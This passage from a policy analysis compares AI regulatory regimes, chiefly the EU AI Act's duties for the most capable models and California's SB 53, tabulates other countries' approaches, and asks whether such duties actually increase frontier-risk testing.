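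The scandal also affected legislation. In March, Lam Le wrote that Europe was still debating whether to ban Grok and AI nudity tools. The EU has since amended the AI Act to ban AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026, together with the ban on child sexual abuse material. The change shifts some responsibility from the platform that spreads an image to the company that supplies the AI system, so developers without a social network also have to consider the problem.

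There is little sign that the episode made xAI more careful about other dangers. The company still failed overall in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Enforcement of illegal-content rules led xAI to add a safeguard against one kind of image, which it could do without learning anything about cyberattacks or deception.

### Severe-risk duties in the EU and California

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models require every provider to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

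A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. It names four risks that developers must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

A company that follows the code writes a safety framework and gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model enters the European market. The report contains evaluation results and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators normally have to take part.

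OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that refuses the code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

The duties began in August 2025, though older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

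California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons, cyberattacks, other serious crimes by an AI system, or loss of control. When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

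Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and violations can cost up to $1 million each.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its own tests rather than run prescribed ones, and penalises it for failing to follow its framework or making misleading claims about it. Outsiders can then compare what the company does with what it published. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The dispute would have mattered much less if the framework had been only a voluntary promise.

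Under California's design, companies can comply more easily if they promise less, so a cautious lawyer might advise vaguer commitments. The EU's code is less vulnerable to this problem because it specifies which risks to examine. But most of the detail under the EU's code goes to regulators, while California makes more of the evidence public.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who defines the values or risks | Test before release? | What developers measure | Main sanction | Frontier-risk duties? | Observed response |
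|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, public chatbots | Communist Party and state | Yes | Acceptable answers and refusals | Delayed launch; penalties | No binding tests | Restrictions in models and filters |
| Russia, draft rules | President and parliament | Only for special status | Answers compared with reference data | No special status or state support | None described | Yandex proposed a benchmark |
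| Vietnam | Parliament | None for values | A system's risk level | Depends partly on further rules | None specific to frontier models | Requests for guidance |
| India, 1–15 March 2024 | Government | Permission, with no defined test | Not specified | Unclear | None | Protests; government withdrew the demand |
| US federal purchasing | President | Optional testing by agencies | Accuracy and political bias | Loss of contract; removal costs | None | Published bias evaluations |
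| EU Digital Services Act | EU and national law | Risk assessment for major new features | Illegal content and wider social risks | 6% of turnover | None | X restricted Grok |
| UK Online Safety Act | Parliament | Risk assessment before major changes | Illegal content and harm to children | £18 million or 10% of revenue | None | X restricted Grok |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | EU law and code of practice | Yes, by the developer | Weapons, cyber, control and manipulation risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal | Yes | Most leading Western developers signed the code |
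| California, SB 53 | State law | Yes, by the developer | Catastrophic risks, under its own framework | $1 million per violation | Yes | Published frameworks |

The regimes that test political values before release have no equivalent test for frontier risks, and those that require frontier-risk assessments do not prescribe political values. This suggests that the two tasks may conflict, but each group contains only a few regimes, and the difference could have more to do with the kind of government involved. An authoritarian government has a particular reason to care how models answer political questions, while California's government would face constitutional limits if it tried to prescribe those answers.

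### Do severe-risk duties produce more testing?

Companies subject to the EU and Californian duties publish more about severe risks than Chinese companies do, but much of the difference predates the laws. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta had one by February 2025. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so the laws made an existing practice compulsory.

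Some of the influence ran from the laboratories to the lawmakers. SB 53 requires a framework and a report on each model, both of which the leading companies were already producing. California could require these with little added burden because the companies that knew how to produce them were there. Comparing California with Vietnam, which has no laboratory of comparable size to regulate, therefore reveals little about what SB 53 added.

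Companies under the same duties also behave very differently, as the gap between Anthropic and xAI in the July 2026 index suggests. Mistral is based in France and signed the EU's code, yet it scored no better on risk assessment than DeepSeek. The Commission could not yet fine anyone when the institute published those grades, so they are a poor guide to how Mistral will behave now, but they show that a legal duty alone did not produce much public evidence of testing.

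Location does not fully explain the grades either, because xAI and Anthropic are both Californian companies. The three highest-graded companies all have very capable models, a lot of money and staff who worried about severe risks before governments required it. Their models also gave them more to test, since a developer whose model can barely write working code learns little from an elaborate cyberattack evaluation.

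The legal thresholds strengthen this effect by exempting models trained with less computing power. Training computation is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a piece of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold if they are capable enough, but otherwise a company whose models fall below the thresholds may face no severe-risk duties, wherever it is based.

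Britain has no law requiring frontier-risk tests, yet it has one of the most active government testers, UK AISI. Companies have given the institute access voluntarily. A country can therefore get more testing by paying for expertise, at least while companies cooperate. A legal duty matters most for companies that would otherwise decline, and there is the least evidence about those companies.

The EU's enforcement powers could provide better evidence, because the AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. If Alibaba offered a model above the threshold in Europe, it would still face China's value mandate at home but would have a new duty to assess frontier risks. If it published or commissioned more tests for severe risks on that model than on similar ones sold only in China, the new duty would be a likely reason. If it kept the model out of Europe, the law would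 have changed where the company sells but not how it tests.
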